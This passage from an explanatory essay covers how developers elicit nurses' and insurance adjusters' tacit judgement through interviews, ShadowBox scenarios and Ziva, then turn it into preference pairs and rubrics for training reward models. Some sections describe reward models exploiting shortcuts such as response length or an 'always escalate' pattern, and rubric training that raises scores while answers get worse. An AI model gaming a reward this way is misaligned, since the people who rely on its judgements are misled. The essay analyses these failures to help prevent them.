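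The interviewer then returns to each marked point with a set of questions called probes. The wording below is adapted to nurses and adjusters.

| What the probe looks for | Sample question |
|---|---|
| Cues | What did you see or hear at that moment? What did it mean to you? |
| Expectations | What did you think would happen next? What would have surprised you? |
| Goals | What were you trying to achieve by then? Had that changed? |
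| Rejected options | What else could you have done? What put you off? |
| Earlier cases | Did it remind you of another case? How was this one different? |
| Missing information | What did you want to know but couldn't find out? |

Interviewers don't use every probe at every point. They need to know the job's vocabulary well enough to follow the answers and choose the next question. Brown and colleagues hold that it isn't the researcher's role to judge whether the expert chose correctly. Withholding judgment also makes a nurse less likely to fall back on the protocol when answering.

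In the last pass, the interviewer asks what a novice would have missed or done differently, and what the practitioner would have done if one detail had changed. In a study of referrals to intensive care, consultants answering the novice question often recalled actual mistakes by less experienced doctors. People may find it easier to describe what someone else overlooks than to list what they notice themselves.

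### An invented interview with an adjuster

In this invented excerpt, an adjuster has chosen a claim for £2,300 of tools stolen from a garden shed. The claimant had no receipts. On the timeline, the adjuster has marked a phone call on the third day as the moment her view changed.

The interviewer asked what she had thought of the claim before the call. "Padded," she said. "Every price was a round number and everything was the top brand." The interviewer asked what she had expected from the call. "If someone's made up a list, you ask about one thing on it and they go vague. Or the list gets longer." Then the interviewer asked what had happened. "He took something off. He said the big drill was his brother's, so it shouldn't be on there. Then he went on about a sander with a dodgy switch that he'd been meaning to fix."

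The interviewer asked what she was trying to do by the end of the call. "Get him paid," she said. "Before that I was trying to catch him out, if I'm honest." She had thought of sending the standard letter demanding receipts, but "he'd have sent me nothing, and then I'd be refusing a man I believed." She said a trainee would have seen the round numbers, sent the letter and never rung. Finally, the interviewer asked what would have changed if the claimant had left the drill on the list. After a while she said, "Then the sander wouldn't have been enough. I'd have wanted photos of the shed."

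An analyst could summarise the interview as follows, with a third row from later in the conversation.

| Point | Assessment | Cues | Goal | Rejected option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | Probably padded | Round prices, top brands, no receipts | Test the list | Sending the standard letter |
| Day 3 (shift) | Honest, with poor paperwork | He removed an item and described a fault | Get him paid | Refusing for lack of receipts |
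| Day 4 (elaboration) | Honest, but guessing at prices | He quoted new prices for old tools | Agree second-hand values | Asking for proof of every item |

The claim file might contain only "no receipts, spoke to insured, settled". The interview adds the cue that changed the adjuster's mind and the norm behind it, roughly that a claimant who corrects the list against his own interest has earned some trust. Her answer about the drill also suggests how much that cue mattered, though she was guessing at her own behaviour. A developer could check her guess by showing other adjusters the same claim with and without the correction.

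### The neonatal nurses

Some of the best-documented uses of the CDM involve nurses who care for premature and very small babies. Militello (1995), in *A Cognitive Task Analysis of NICU Nurses' Patient Assessment Skills*, studied how nurses in neonatal intensive care units (NICUs) recognise necrotising enterocolitis, an infection that kills part of the bowel. At the time, 20% to 40% of affected babies died. Early detection is critical, but the first signs are subtle, and a baby without the disease may well show any of them at some point.

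Militello interviewed 19 nurses from three hospitals. Fourteen had worked in neonatal intensive care for at least five years, with an average of ten, and their managers had nominated them as experts in assessing patients. The other five had worked there for one to three years. The individual interviews lasted one and a half to two hours. The interviewer asked first for an incident in which the nurse suspected the disease and was right, then one in which she suspected it and was wrong, and finally one in which she missed the early signs or thought the problem was something else.

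The second and third questions strengthen the design because people asked for a memorable case tend to offer a success, and researchers can't learn from successes alone which cues mislead. Not every nurse had a story of each kind, however. Militello reports 117 shifts (any changes in the nurses' assessments) and an average of 3.8 per incident, which implies about 31 incidents, or fewer than two per nurse.

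Analysts coded each shift for the cues the nurse had noticed or looked for, how concerned she was, whether she suspected the disease, and what she did. To check the coding, two people independently coded a random sample of 24 shifts. Cohen's kappa, which here measures agreement between the two coders, was 0.815 for level of concern, 0.808 for cues, 0.739 for suspecting the disease and 0.495 for the nurse's actions. One person then coded the rest. The low agreement on actions is a concern because the study's main result is about what nurses do.

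That result is a rule for when to watch and when to call a doctor. It sorts the signs into three groups:

- **Early bowel signs** include a swelling belly, milk or fluid left in the stomach, visible loops of bowel, vomiting and traces of blood that only a test can detect in the stool.
- **Signs of infection** include changes in colour or activity, poor circulation, an unstable temperature, and more frequent pauses in breathing or slowing of the heart. The list also includes "look of the baby".
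- **Late bowel signs** include a hard, tender or discoloured abdomen, the absence of bowel sounds, visible blood in the stool and a dramatic change in any early sign.

| What the nurse finds | What she does |
|---|---|
| One or two early bowel signs | Begins to suspect the disease and looks for more bowel signs and for infection |
| Two or more early bowel signs, plus signs of infection | In most cases tells a doctor or the charge nurse, so that staff can stop feeds and a doctor can examine the baby |
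| Any late bowel sign | Calls the doctor immediately |

The textbooks Militello consulted listed the common signs, but often didn't separate early ones from late ones. They focused on the abdomen and included little about the rest of the baby. The nurses' accounts added the order in which signs appear, the combinations that matter and the point at which to act. Experienced nurses also interpreted each sign in the context of the particular baby. If something was out of range, they searched the chart for a harmless explanation before treating it as a warning.

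The rule is unusually easy for a developer to use, since its three lines could become rubric criteria almost unchanged. But it doesn't cover a baby with one early bowel sign and several signs of infection, or one with four bowel signs and no infection. A developer would have to ask the nurses about such cases. The rule also lists "look of the baby" as a cue without describing it. Militello left laboratory results out of the rule and didn't test whether following it helped babies, so the rule describes practice in three units in the 1990s and isn't medical guidance.

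Militello expected experienced nurses to assess babies differently from less experienced ones, and was surprised to find few differences. She suggested that the less experienced group had too much experience, because all five had at least two years in nursing. Other explanations are also plausible. A group of five could reveal only a very large difference. Nurses also chose their own incidents, and the newer ones may have chosen those they understood best. Or the nurses may have been following a norm that colleagues pass on within a year or two, in which case a developer wouldn't need to recruit veterans to learn it. A comparison with newly qualified nurses would have helped to separate these possibilities.

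An earlier study by Beth Crandall and Karen Getchell-Reiter (1993) examined how neonatal nurses recognise sepsis, the body's dangerous reaction to an infection. Some nurses could tell that a baby was developing an infection before the blood tests came back positive, but at first they couldn't explain how. When the researchers took them through particular incidents, the nurses described specific cues and patterns, some of which weren't yet in the medical or nursing literature. A few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults, so a nurse or a model that relied on general knowledge of sepsis could have misread them. In *The Design, Development, and Application of Cognitive Task Analysis Methods*, a review of her career's research, Militello (2026) reports that a separate group of nurses judged findings from this line of work accurate, useful and specific.

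*The Critical Decision Method in Uncovering the Cognitive Work of Nursing* (Gazarian, 2012) reviews eight nursing studies that used the method. Those about clinical situations found that nurses follow patterns of faint, ambiguous signs over time rather than relying on single cues, and keep comparing the patient's present state with the previous one. A training case that describes a patient at one moment therefore leaves out the changes nurses depend on, even if it lists every sign correctly.

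### How much experts leave out

Surgeons teaching a procedure have good reason to describe every step, so their teaching is a useful test of how much experts omit. Sullivan and colleagues (2014), in *The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations*, filmed three surgeons teaching a cricothyrotomy, an emergency operation that opens the airway through the front of the neck. They then interviewed the same surgeons using cognitive task analysis, first letting each describe the procedure freely and then prompting for more. They used a reference list of 46 steps as the standard.

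| Type of step | Steps on the list | Average share omitted when teaching |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical knowledge | 14 | 71% |
| Action | 27 | 51% |
| Decision | 5 | 73% |

The surgeons were best at describing what to do with their hands, but they explained how to do it for only 13% of the action steps. In the interviews, they described 44% of all 46 steps without prompting and 66% with it, so even with prompting they left out about a third.

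The sample is tiny. Three surgeons and five decision steps gave only 15 chances to omit a decision, so one more omission would have moved the 73% by almost seven points. The study also had no comparison group of surgeons who simply went through the procedure a second time, and that repetition might have jogged their memories without any special technique.

The researchers built the reference list from CTA interviews with three other surgeons. If all three left out a step because it had become automatic, the list lacks it too and the study wouldn't count it as an omission, so the true omission rate may be higher than the study suggests. On the other hand, some listed steps may be one surgeon's habit that another can reasonably skip. The list can show that surgeons say more when prompted, but not how complete their accounts are.

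Clark, Pugh and colleagues (2012) also note, in *The Use of Cognitive Task Analysis to Improve Instructional Descriptions of Procedures*, that research in a variety of fields has found that experts omit critical information about their judgements and decisions. The geology students in Shadbolt's review stated only about 30% of the full answer. Decisions are among the things experts most often leave out, which matters more than the exact percentages because decisions are what a developer interested in norms most wants to learn about.

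The knowledge that interviews do recover seems useful. Brown and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 20 studies of CTA-based training, which found an average benefit of 0.87 standard deviations, a large effect. The learners in those studies were people, who can fill gaps in an explanation from their experience of the job, so a model may get less from the same material.

### Weaknesses of remembered incidents

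A nurse describing a baby she was right to worry about already knows that the baby fell ill. She may remember the grey skin because it turned out to matter and forget three other things that worried her just as much. She may also give reasons she worked out afterwards, a risk familiar from Nisbett and Wilson's experiments. Interviewers using the CDM reduce these risks by asking what the person saw at a particular point before asking for explanations, but they can't eliminate them.

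Militello's 2026 review cites research in which people gave the same account of an incident three and five months after the first interview. This suggests that their memories were stable but doesn't show that the first account was right, since people can repeat a mistaken story consistently. Brown and colleagues reply that CTA doesn't try to establish exactly what happened, only how the expert dealt with it. That may be enough for a management researcher, but a developer has to be stricter because a model will learn whatever cue the nurse names, whether or not it influenced her. Work records can help. If the nurse remembers being alarmed by a rise in the baby's breathing rate, the chart should show that rise before the call.

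Like other interviews, the CDM is weakest on automatic judgements. Klein and MacGregor found it hardest to obtain cues when officers had recognised the situation at once, and easier when they had time to deliberate.

Interviews about incidents also over-represent memorable cases. *Naturalistic Decision Making Tools* (Klein, 2020) defines the CDM as a technique for "nonroutine incidents", but most of a nurse's decisions are routine. An invented example shows how this can skew a dataset. Suppose 50 of 1,000 babies develop the bowel disease, and a swelling belly appears in 80% of those babies and 30% of the others. The sign then appears in 40 sick babies and 285 well ones, so a baby who has it has about a 12% chance of the disease. Now suppose interviews produce 20 stories about sick babies and 10 about false alarms. The sign appears in 16 of the stories about sick babies and perhaps in all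 10 of the false alarms, since something must have prompted them. Among the babies in the stories who have the sign, 62% have the disease. A model that learned the risk from these stories would call the doctor far too often.

Militello's three questions leave out the cases that would correct this, in which a nurse rightly left alone a baby with a worrying sign. An interviewer could add a fourth question about such cases, although nurses may not remember many of them.

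An accurate account of an expert's judgement doesn't show that the judgement is good. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, Kahneman and Klein argue that intuition can be trusted only when events are predictable enough to learn from and the person has had the chance to learn from them. They also warn that confidence is not a reliable sign of being right. Neonatal nurses usually find out what happened to the baby, but the adjuster who believed the man with the sander will probably never learn whether the man owned it.

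The CDM is also labor-intensive. Militello's 19 interviews took between 28 and 38 hours and yielded 117 shifts, so each shift took roughly 15 to 20 minutes of interviewing, not counting transcription and coding. In the study of emergency commanders, 31 people produced more than 51 hours of recordings. Interviews run by AI may reduce the labor. At these rates, though, the CDM can't supply thousands of training examples. Its most practical use is to discover which cues the examples should contain.

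### Observation, simulation and panels

Shadowing practitioners, like auditing work records, yields more routine cases, and it is the most direct way to get them. An observer can ask why a nurse walked past a baby before anyone knows the outcome, so hindsight can't shape the answer. But an observer may wait weeks to see a baby develop a rare disease, so the critical decision method (CDM) is better suited to rare cases.

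The simulation interview lets researchers choose the incident. The practitioner works through an invented incident, which can be just a written description, and then answers CDM-style probes about it. The interviewer doesn't have to find a suitable story or reconstruct its timeline, which beginners find difficult. Militello helped to develop the technique in the 1990s as part of a simpler set of CTA methods. In a test of these methods, graduate students with no CTA experience took a six-hour workshop and then obtained relevant, accurate material from firefighters and naval technicians.

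Militello, Salwei and colleagues tried this on a much larger scale in *Adapting Cognitive Task Analysis Methods for Use in a Large Sample Simulation* (2023). Interviewers questioned 102 anaesthesiologists after each of four realistic simulated emergencies. The researchers had trouble training a large, scattered team of interviewers, keeping their methods consistent, and analysing the many transcripts. They standardised the questions further and did the analysis in stages. They also had to overcome social norms that hindered good interviewing, perhaps including a reluctance to make a senior doctor explain the obvious.

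An analysis of 64 transcripts found that the anaesthesiologists' accounts of their decisions varied with the challenges in each emergency, as they should if the interviews were working. It also found that anaesthesiologists interpreted and managed the same case differently. Interviews about real incidents can't easily reveal such differences, because when two nurses describe different babies, their accounts may differ because of the babies rather than the nurses.

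Interviews about real incidents can show the designers of a simulation which cues to include. Patterson, Militello and colleagues (2016), in *Leveraging the Critical Decision Method to Develop Simulation-Based Training*, used 14 CDM interviews with junior and senior doctors at a children's hospital to build simulated cases of sepsis. The interviews yielded 23 incidents and showed that doctors judged circulation in a child's hands and feet in several ways. One cue was cold skin, so the team wrapped the mannequin's hands and feet in ice before each session. They also slowed down the cases, because real children often deteriorated gradually and standard training scenarios tended to start late in the illness.

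When 18 doctors tried three of the sepsis cases each, they recognised sepsis in only 19 of 54 attempts. The odds of recognising it were 2.6 times as high for experts as for novices, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.5 to 13.8, so the data are compatible with no difference. The cases were hard, but the test was too small to show that they captured what experts know.

Interviews and simulations don't settle which of the experts' answers a profession would endorse. *Using the Delphi technique and critical decisions method* (Saravanan, Jones and colleagues, 2026) paired the CDM with a Delphi study to help teach nursing students to recognise sepsis in adults. In a Delphi study, a panel answers questions in rounds and sees a summary of the group's answers between rounds. The CDM interviews supplied decisions and cues for realistic scenarios, while a panel of sepsis leaders worked towards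 agreement on what the curriculum should contain and how to teach it.

Combining interviews with a panel makes sense, because an interview can explore one person's judgement in depth and a panel can show whether others share it. But in this project the two ran at the same time and answered different questions, so the panel's agreement on a curriculum doesn't confirm the cues from the interviews. For unwritten norms, it would be better to run the interviews first and then ask a panel of working nurses from several wards, rather than leaders in the field, to rate each cue and each proposed rule. Panel members should be able to say that a cue or rule isn't used on their ward.

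## Turning practitioners' judgements into preference data

Under the rule Militello drew from neonatal nurses, one or two early bowel signs are a reason to keep watching a baby, while two or more along with signs of infection are usually a reason to call a doctor. To teach a model this rule through preference pairs, a developer has to write cases in which the rule determines the better response and let nurses choose between responses. If the cases are badly chosen, the model can learn something different.

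### A pair that reverses

The two invented cases below differ only in the colour of the baby's skin.

| | Case 1 | Case 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Baby | Born at 28 weeks, now 12 days old | Same |
| Belly | 1.5 cm bigger than this morning | Same |
| Stomach | Some milk left from the last feed | Same |
| Skin | Pink, as before | Grey since the last feed |
| Nurses prefer to | Keep watching | Notify the doctor |

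Both cases come with the same two responses:

- **Keep watching:** "I'll measure the belly again in an hour and look for other bowel signs and for infection."
- **Notify the doctor:** "I'll phone the doctor now, report what I've found and ask whether to stop feeds."

A growing belly works well as shared background because it can't determine the answer by itself. Nurses in the study mentioned it in 29% of the changes in assessment at the lowest level of concern, about 45% at the two middle levels and 19% at the highest. The rule refers to infection signs in the plural, so the developer should also ask some nurses whether grey skin alone is enough.

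If the response that notifies the doctor were always longer or more urgent in tone, a reward model could learn to favour length or urgency. Repeating the same responses word for word prevents this. *DynaCF* (2026) describes a way to check whether a reward model relies on such features. The developer rewrites the preferred response, changing only its formatting, length or tone, then sees whether the reward model switches to the other response.

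Now suppose the developer has only cases like Case 2, which is likely if the cases come from interviews about babies who fell ill. "Notify the doctor" is the preferred response in all of them. The reward model can then reduce its penalty by scoring that response higher for every baby, whatever skin the case describes. A model trained on those scores will notify the doctor about every baby. Testing the reward model on more cases from the same interviews won't reveal the fault, because it will get them all right.

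With Case 1 added, a reward model that always scores notifying above watching, or always does the reverse, gets exactly one of the two cases wrong. To get both right, a model has to use the line about skin.

Other datasets use the same design. *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* (2024) contributes more than 20,000 items in which every context has a counterpart that reverses the preference. *EAVer* (2026), which trains a model to check facts, uses 405 pairs that correct a wrong "supported" verdict and 389 that correct a wrong "unsupported" one, so a model that always gives the same verdict can't satisfy them all. Real cases on a ward will be harder than those in the 2024 dataset, which GPT-4 Turbo wrote with prompts designed to avoid ambiguous items. According to the paper, this made the preferences rather easy to predict.

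One reversal isn't enough either, since a model could learn that grey skin means "call" and ignore everything else. Militello lists five early bowel signs and seven signs of infection. Combining two bowel signs with one infection sign gives 70 possible reversed pairs (10 × 7), which a developer could sample from. But one of the infection signs, the "look of the baby", is not described, so nurses would need to judge it from photographs or video, and the model would need to receive those too.

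### From votes to reward gaps

Suppose ten nurses judge Case 2 and eight prefer to notify the doctor. The Bradley-Terry formula turns a share of votes into a gap between two scores:

gap = ln(0.8/0.2) = ln 4 ≈ 1.39

If eight of the ten prefer to keep watching in Case 1, the gap there is also 1.39, but in favour of watching.

Next, suppose the nurses see the babies on video while the model receives only text that doesn't mention skin. The model's input is now identical in the two cases. If the cases are equally common, 10 of the nurses' 20 votes are for notifying, and the gap is ln(0.5/0.5) = 0. The reward model therefore scores the two responses equally, although most nurses had a clear preference in each case.

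If the mix of cases is uneven, the model learns the mix instead.

| Share of babies with grey skin | Votes for notifying | Reward gap |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 70% | 62% | 0.49 |
| 100% | 80% | 1.39 |

The bottom row shows the "always escalate" problem again. In the middle row, the model mildly favours phoning about every baby, only because the developer happened to collect more cases of sick babies than well ones. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) studies this general problem under the name "hidden context".

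These gaps are less exact than they look. With only ten nurses, eight votes are compatible with a true share from about 49% to 94%, so the gap could be anywhere from about zero to 2.8. If the vote is unanimous, the formula gives an infinite gap, and something else in the training has to stop the scores from growing further apart indefinitely.

Adding a third response creates another difficulty. Militello's rule allows the nurse to tell the charge nurse instead of a doctor. Suppose 80% of nurses prefer the doctor to the charge nurse, and 80% prefer the charge nurse to watching. The two score gaps add up to 2.77, so the formula predicts that 94% will prefer the doctor to watching. If real nurses split 70 to 30 on that question, no set of scores fits all three results. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) examines when such scores can represent people's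 actual preferences, and warns that the formula's assumption may not hold. With two responses per case, scores can fit any split short of unanimity, which is a good reason to use only two in the first dataset.

### JudgmentBench

A rubric for Case 2 might give five points for notifying the doctor, two for reporting both the belly and the skin colour, and one for asking about feeds. It makes the norm explicit and covers details that the pair leaves out, such as what to say on the phone.

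In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared the two formats using practising attorneys. They took 30 tasks from BigLaw Bench, a private collection that the legal AI company Harvey built to represent the work of large law firms. Sixteen were transactional tasks, such as revising an indemnification clause, and 14 were litigation tasks, such as drafting questions for a first client interview. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 answered each task at three levels of quality: excellent, good and intermediate. Its instructions set the level of analytical depth, precision, completeness, clear reasoning, judgement and nuance together.

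The 51 attorneys had a median of ten years' experience. Eleven worked at two large American firms and took part pro bono, and the data company Snorkel AI recruited the other 40. For each task, an attorney received one answer from each level and either scored all three against Harvey's rubric or compared them in pairs, which education researchers call comparative judgement. The two methods alternated from one task to the next, so nobody did the same task both ways.

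| | Pairs | Rubrics |
|---|---|---|
| Judgements | 1,530 | 1,539 |
| Mean rank correlation with the intended order | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| Win rate per judgement | 0.669 | 0.542 |
| Median time per judgement | 1.92 minutes | 4.73 minutes |

The rank correlation compares the intended order of the three levels with the order obtained by pooling all the attorneys' judgements of a task. It is 1 if the two orders match, 0.5 if two neighbouring levels are swapped, and −1 if the order is reversed. The win rate is the share of individual comparisons in which an attorney preferred the answer from the higher level, or gave it the higher score, with ties counting as half.

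Comparing pairs took less than half as long as scoring with the rubric. This is a fair comparison for three answers, because both methods then need three judgements, but it wouldn't hold for a large set. Ten answers need ten rubric scores, which would take about 47 minutes, while comparing every possible pair would take 45 judgements and about 86 minutes. A developer with many answers would have to compare only a sample of the pairs.

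The formats differ by 0.758 in rank correlation but only 0.127 in win rate, partly because correlation runs from −1 to 1 but mostly because pooling judgements magnifies differences in accuracy. Each pair of levels within a task received about 17 comparisons. If every attorney is right 66.9% of the time, the rate for pairs, and their errors are independent, a majority of 17 is right about 93% of the time. At the rubrics' rate of 54.2%, that falls to about 64%. The pooled results were close to these rough estimates. Pairs put two levels in the intended order 91% of the time, and rubrics 57%.

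Pooling can't correct an error that everyone shares. If a rubric gives no points for what makes an answer excellent, a thousand attorneys who apply it faithfully will agree on the wrong order. Pooled choices avoid that problem, although attorneys can share a bias of their own. A developer who can afford only one attorney per comparison should expect accuracy close to the win rate, with about one choice in three wrong.

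### How far the result holds

One model wrote the answers at every quality level, following instructions to write better or worse. An attorney with more than 30 years' experience thought the differences between levels were realistic, but nobody independently established that the "excellent" answers were excellent. The higher-level answer was also longer in 99.3% of the comparisons.

To find out how much length mattered, the researchers had 12 attorneys repeat 300 comparisons. The excellent answer stayed the same, but Claude wrote a longer version of the weaker one. The excellent answer's win rate fell from 70.3% to 43.7%.

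If being longer helps an answer exactly as much as being shorter hurts it, the win rate at equal length would be halfway between those figures, at 57.0%, and about two thirds of the attorneys' original preference above chance would be associated with length. The 57.0% is close to the 54.2% for rubrics, but the two figures come from different sets of comparisons, and length may have helped the rubric scores too. The estimate is also imprecise, since the share of the preference unrelated to length could be anywhere from 6% to 57%. The attorneys may also have had good reason to favour longer answers, because a legal answer that covers more exceptions usually takes more words.

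The results also differed by seniority, which raises another doubt. Attorneys with four to seven years' experience chose the higher-level answer 74% of the time, but those with 20 years or more did so only 56% of the time. The most senior group had only seven people, but they may have been less impressed by length, or they may have cared about something that the instructions to Claude didn't vary. Anyone looking for unwritten norms would want to know which explanation is right.

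The study used Harvey's existing rubrics, which weren't designed to separate these three levels. Answers from different levels received the same number of points in about three quarters of the criterion-by-criterion comparisons. A rubric with finer criteria might have done much better. The study also covered only evaluation, so it doesn't show which format trains a better model.

Part of the result holds despite these doubts. Eight language models that judged the same material all had higher win rates with pairs than with rubrics. When the researchers mixed the six qualities, so that an answer could be deep but imprecise, GPT-5.4 still did better with pairs, by 0.58 to 0.45. Pairs seem to be quicker for a small set and at least as good at capturing an overall impression of quality, but the size of their advantage is much less certain.

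### The reply for rubrics

Nagl (2026), in *SoK*, reviews ways of grading written legal answers. He accepts that comparing answers in pairs recovered the intended order better, but argues that rubrics should be the default wherever someone may need to check or challenge a grade.

A rubric gives reasons for a grade by showing which criteria an answer met, so a student can dispute one of them instead of the whole grade. An outsider can also audit the standard and how the grader applied it. The standard stays fixed, whereas a preference records only that one answer was judged better than another. Practitioners on a ward could prefer a model's response in every comparison, and it could still be unsafe if all the alternatives were worse.

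Nagl also criticises JudgmentBench directly, because its rubrics had never been validated against graded answers and its levels raised or lowered every quality together. Real answers differ in which issues they address, and he argues that rubrics detect those differences.

Some of the studies he reviews support him. On a German mock exam, the spread between graders' marks was 2.94 points with a marking scheme and 5.25 without one, on an 18-point scale. On four American law school finals, GPT-5's grades correlated with the professors' at 0.78 to 0.93 when it had their rubrics, and at 0.66 to 0.80 when it had only a simple prompt. Comparing answers in pairs with the rubric brought no further improvement. This last result is in some tension with JudgmentBench, but the target was different. A professor's grade probably reflects the professor's own rubric, which gives a grader using the same rubric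 an advantage.

Much of the argument draws on German exam law, which entitles candidates to reasons for their grades. A model in training has no such right, but a hospital about to use it has a strong interest in knowing what its developer rewarded, and thousands of choices recorded without reasons would be hard to inspect.

But rubrics take a lot of expert time. For one Chinese legal benchmark in Nagl's review, each item took about three expert hours to build, including its rubric. Adding up points can also produce the wrong verdict. In a Polish study, a language model with the official criteria and the correct legal analysis gave three draft judgments 85 to 90 points out of 100. The exam committee had given them 8 to 37 points and failed all three for fundamental errors. A response to Case 2 could likewise score highly for describing the signs well and completing the chart, even if it never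 phoned the doctor.

### Rubrics as rewards

Developers also use rubric points directly as the reward in training. *RUBAS* (2026) mentions applications in medicine, science, instruction following and complex multi-turn tasks. Yang and colleagues cite work in which this method beat preference-trained reward models at instruction following, and beat a judge's overall ratings in medicine and science. They add that reference answers in those fields are unusually clean, so the result may not carry over to professions where experts disagree about what a good answer is.

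*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found that training a 4-billion-parameter model on rubric points raised its score for covering the requirements from 26.6 to 32.1 but lowered its score for appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0. The untrained model had scored well on appropriateness partly because its cautious answers left most requirements unmet. A revised rubric design brought appropriateness back up to 36.8 without losing coverage. Ordinary rubric training also had a benefit, raising the average score on seven other benchmarks by 6.4 points.

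This matters for unwritten norms because many of them are about restraint. The Copenhagen nurses don't phone about every score of 3, and a sensible adjuster doesn't ask for a receipt for flip-flops. If a rubric mostly lists things to mention, the easiest way to earn points is to mention everything. Criteria that deduct points for unnecessary actions should help, but only if the practitioners who write them think of those actions.

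Adding up points also loses information. Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* that two responses can meet quite different criteria and receive the same reward. They replaced fixed points with a statistical model that treats each verdict as evidence of overall quality, much as some exam boards treat answers to test questions. Training with this method gave an average score across four sets of tasks 1.7 points higher than standard training did. The method assumes that meeting any criterion indicates higher quality, which seems reasonable for most rubrics but not for one whose criteria conflict.

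### ShadowBox

A preference pair records the nurse's choice but not her reason for it. ShadowBox, a method for training people, records both. Neil Hintze, a battalion chief in the New York City Fire Department, developed the original version to prepare firefighters for unusual emergencies.

*The ShadowBox Approach to Cognitive Skills Training* (Klein and Borders, 2016) describes a training method built on scenarios that stop at several decision points. At each one, the trainee ranks a few options, typically three to six, and writes down the reasons. The options may be actions, goals to prioritise, cues to watch or information to seek. The trainee then sees how a panel of experts ranked the same options and why. If the experts disagreed and the organisers couldn't resolve the difference, the trainee also sees the minority view.

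In Hintze's own trial, 14 fire officers who saw the panel's answers scored 86.9 for agreement with the panel on a final scenario. Another 15, who worked through the same scenarios without seeing the answers, scored 73.6. The first group's score was 18% higher.

Klein and Borders wrote scenarios about military encounters with civilians. Among Marines who saw a panel's answers, agreement with the panel's first choices rose from 46% in the first scenario to 59% in the fourth, after about three hours. Marines who never saw the answers finished at 44%. In a second trial, which had no comparison group, 30 army officers worked on tablets for an average of 47 minutes, and their agreement rose from 48% to 58%. The paper reports these as improvements of 28% and 21%, which are relative figures.

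Both trials measured agreement with the panel, not performance on the job. They also can't show that the written reasons caused the results, because no group saw the rankings without them.

The researchers started with a panel of eight experienced experts and excluded five because their answers didn't fit the approach the training was meant to teach, which was to build civilians' trust. This was sensible, since the five had plenty of combat experience but little experience of working cooperatively with civilians. Still, most of the original panel disagreed with what became the expert answer. A developer who did the same and recorded only the final rankings would leave no sign of the disagreement.

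Ranking four options gives six preference pairs, so a scenario with five decision points gives 30 pairs per expert, all linked to written reasons. Those 30 carry less information than 30 separate judgements, because pairs from one ranking depend on each other. Klein notes in *Situational Judgement Tests vs. ShadowBox* that the options include foils, which are likely to attract people who misunderstand the situation. Foils would make good rejected responses, since a reward model learns little from pairs in which the rejected response is absurd.

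The type of question also matters. Klein and Borders report that child protection caseworkers tried to follow the guidelines when they had to choose an action. Skilled and average caseworkers differed much more sharply when asked which priority to put first or which cue to monitor. A developer who only asks nurses what they would do may therefore collect answers that follow the protocol. Asking which of four signs they would check next may get closer to how they judge.

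### Ziva

Park, Wang and colleagues built Ziva, a tool that collects a justification for each label (*Facilitating Knowledge Sharing from Domain Experts to Data Scientists*, 2021). They compared five ways of doing this on restaurant reviews labelled positive or negative. Twelve people tried the methods in a laboratory study, and seven data scientists ranked the results by usefulness. Scores in the last column are out of 35.

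| What the person does | Average time | Data scientists' score |
|---|---|---|
| Highlights the words that justify the label | 39 seconds | 12.5 |
| Shortens the review to what justifies the label | 107 seconds | 17.5 |
| Edits the review until the label no longer holds | 107 seconds | 22.5 |
| Highlights words and links them to a concept, such as "food is tasty" | 37 seconds | 22.5 |
| Marks the topic ("cake") and the description ("moist") separately | 82 seconds | 30 |

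Plain highlighting is the usual method and was among the quickest in the laboratory, but the data scientists found it the least useful. The times are only a rough guide, because three to five people used each method. In a larger online study with 88 people, those who highlighted reported more stress than those who edited the reviews.

The most interesting method here is to have the practitioner edit a case until its label no longer applies, because she then writes the reversed pair herself. Park and colleagues took the idea from a data scientist who had used it with legal experts. A developer could show a nurse Case 2 and ask her to change as little as possible until she would keep watching. If she changes the skin colour to pink, she has produced Case 1. If she makes the belly smaller instead, skin colour may not have decided her judgement.

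The developer can also test her explanation by giving the original and edited cases to other nurses without telling them what changed. If their preferences also reverse, that is good evidence that the cue matters to the group, even if nobody can explain why. If they don't, her stated reason may be the kind of spurious explanation Shadbolt warned about, or it may reflect a habit of her own.

Ziva's evidence is weak for this purpose. The participants weren't specialists, and liking or disliking a restaurant is much simpler than suspecting a bowel disease. The researchers also built small rule-based models from ten justified reviews per method. The rules drawn from edited reviews were right 77% of the time when they labelled a review positive and 89% when they labelled one negative, but they found only 8% of the positive reviews and 4% of the negative ones. Today's language models generalise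 far better than those rules, so we can't infer much from the low coverage about what the method could do now.

### Choosing a format for each kind of norm

Rubrics suit norms that are unwritten only because nobody has asked practitioners to state them. An insurance adjuster, for example, can easily say that she doesn't press an honest claimant for a receipt for sandals. Writing that down as a criterion takes less work than collecting dozens of preference pairs, and a colleague can check it more easily.

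A nurse may be unwilling to write "we ignore scores of 3" in a rubric, even anonymously. But when shown two responses, she may still choose the one that waits, because she doesn't have to admit anything to do so. Comparing pairs of responses therefore suits norms that would be risky to state. But the developer may train a model on a breach of protocol without noticing, so someone should review the cases where the preferred response departs from the written rule.

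Reversed pairs have the clearest advantage for norms that have become automatic, provided the case contains the cue the practitioner responds to. Asking the nurse to edit the case, or removing one cue at a time, can then help identify what influenced her judgement.

When a norm exists only in a group's shared practice, developers need to ask many practitioners and record how they split. For example, to find out how valuable an inherited necklace must be before an adjuster should insist on papers, a developer could keep the claimant and photographs the same and change only the necklace's value. Perhaps two adjusters in ten would insist at £500, five at £2,000 and nine at £8,000. Those votes would describe the norm better than any single threshold, and collecting reasons from both sides, in the style of ShadowBox, would show what worried the minority.

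A few norms allow no trade-off. For example, any late bowel sign, such as a hard belly, means calling the doctor immediately. A reward model represents this norm only as a difference in score, which a response that omits the call might make up by being well written. A rubric can instead score any response that omits the call in such a case as zero, however good the rest of it is.

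## Handling disagreement and deciding which norms to teach

Suppose ten adjusters judge the same claim for an inherited necklace worth £2,000, and five would pay while the other five would insist on papers. A developer needs to know why they disagree before deciding what to do about it. Perhaps the case didn't mention whether the claimant was cooperative, so each adjuster guessed. Perhaps some of them would answer differently if asked again next month. The two groups may work for insurers with different habits, or they may agree on the facts but disagree about what an insurer owes someone who can't prove a loss.

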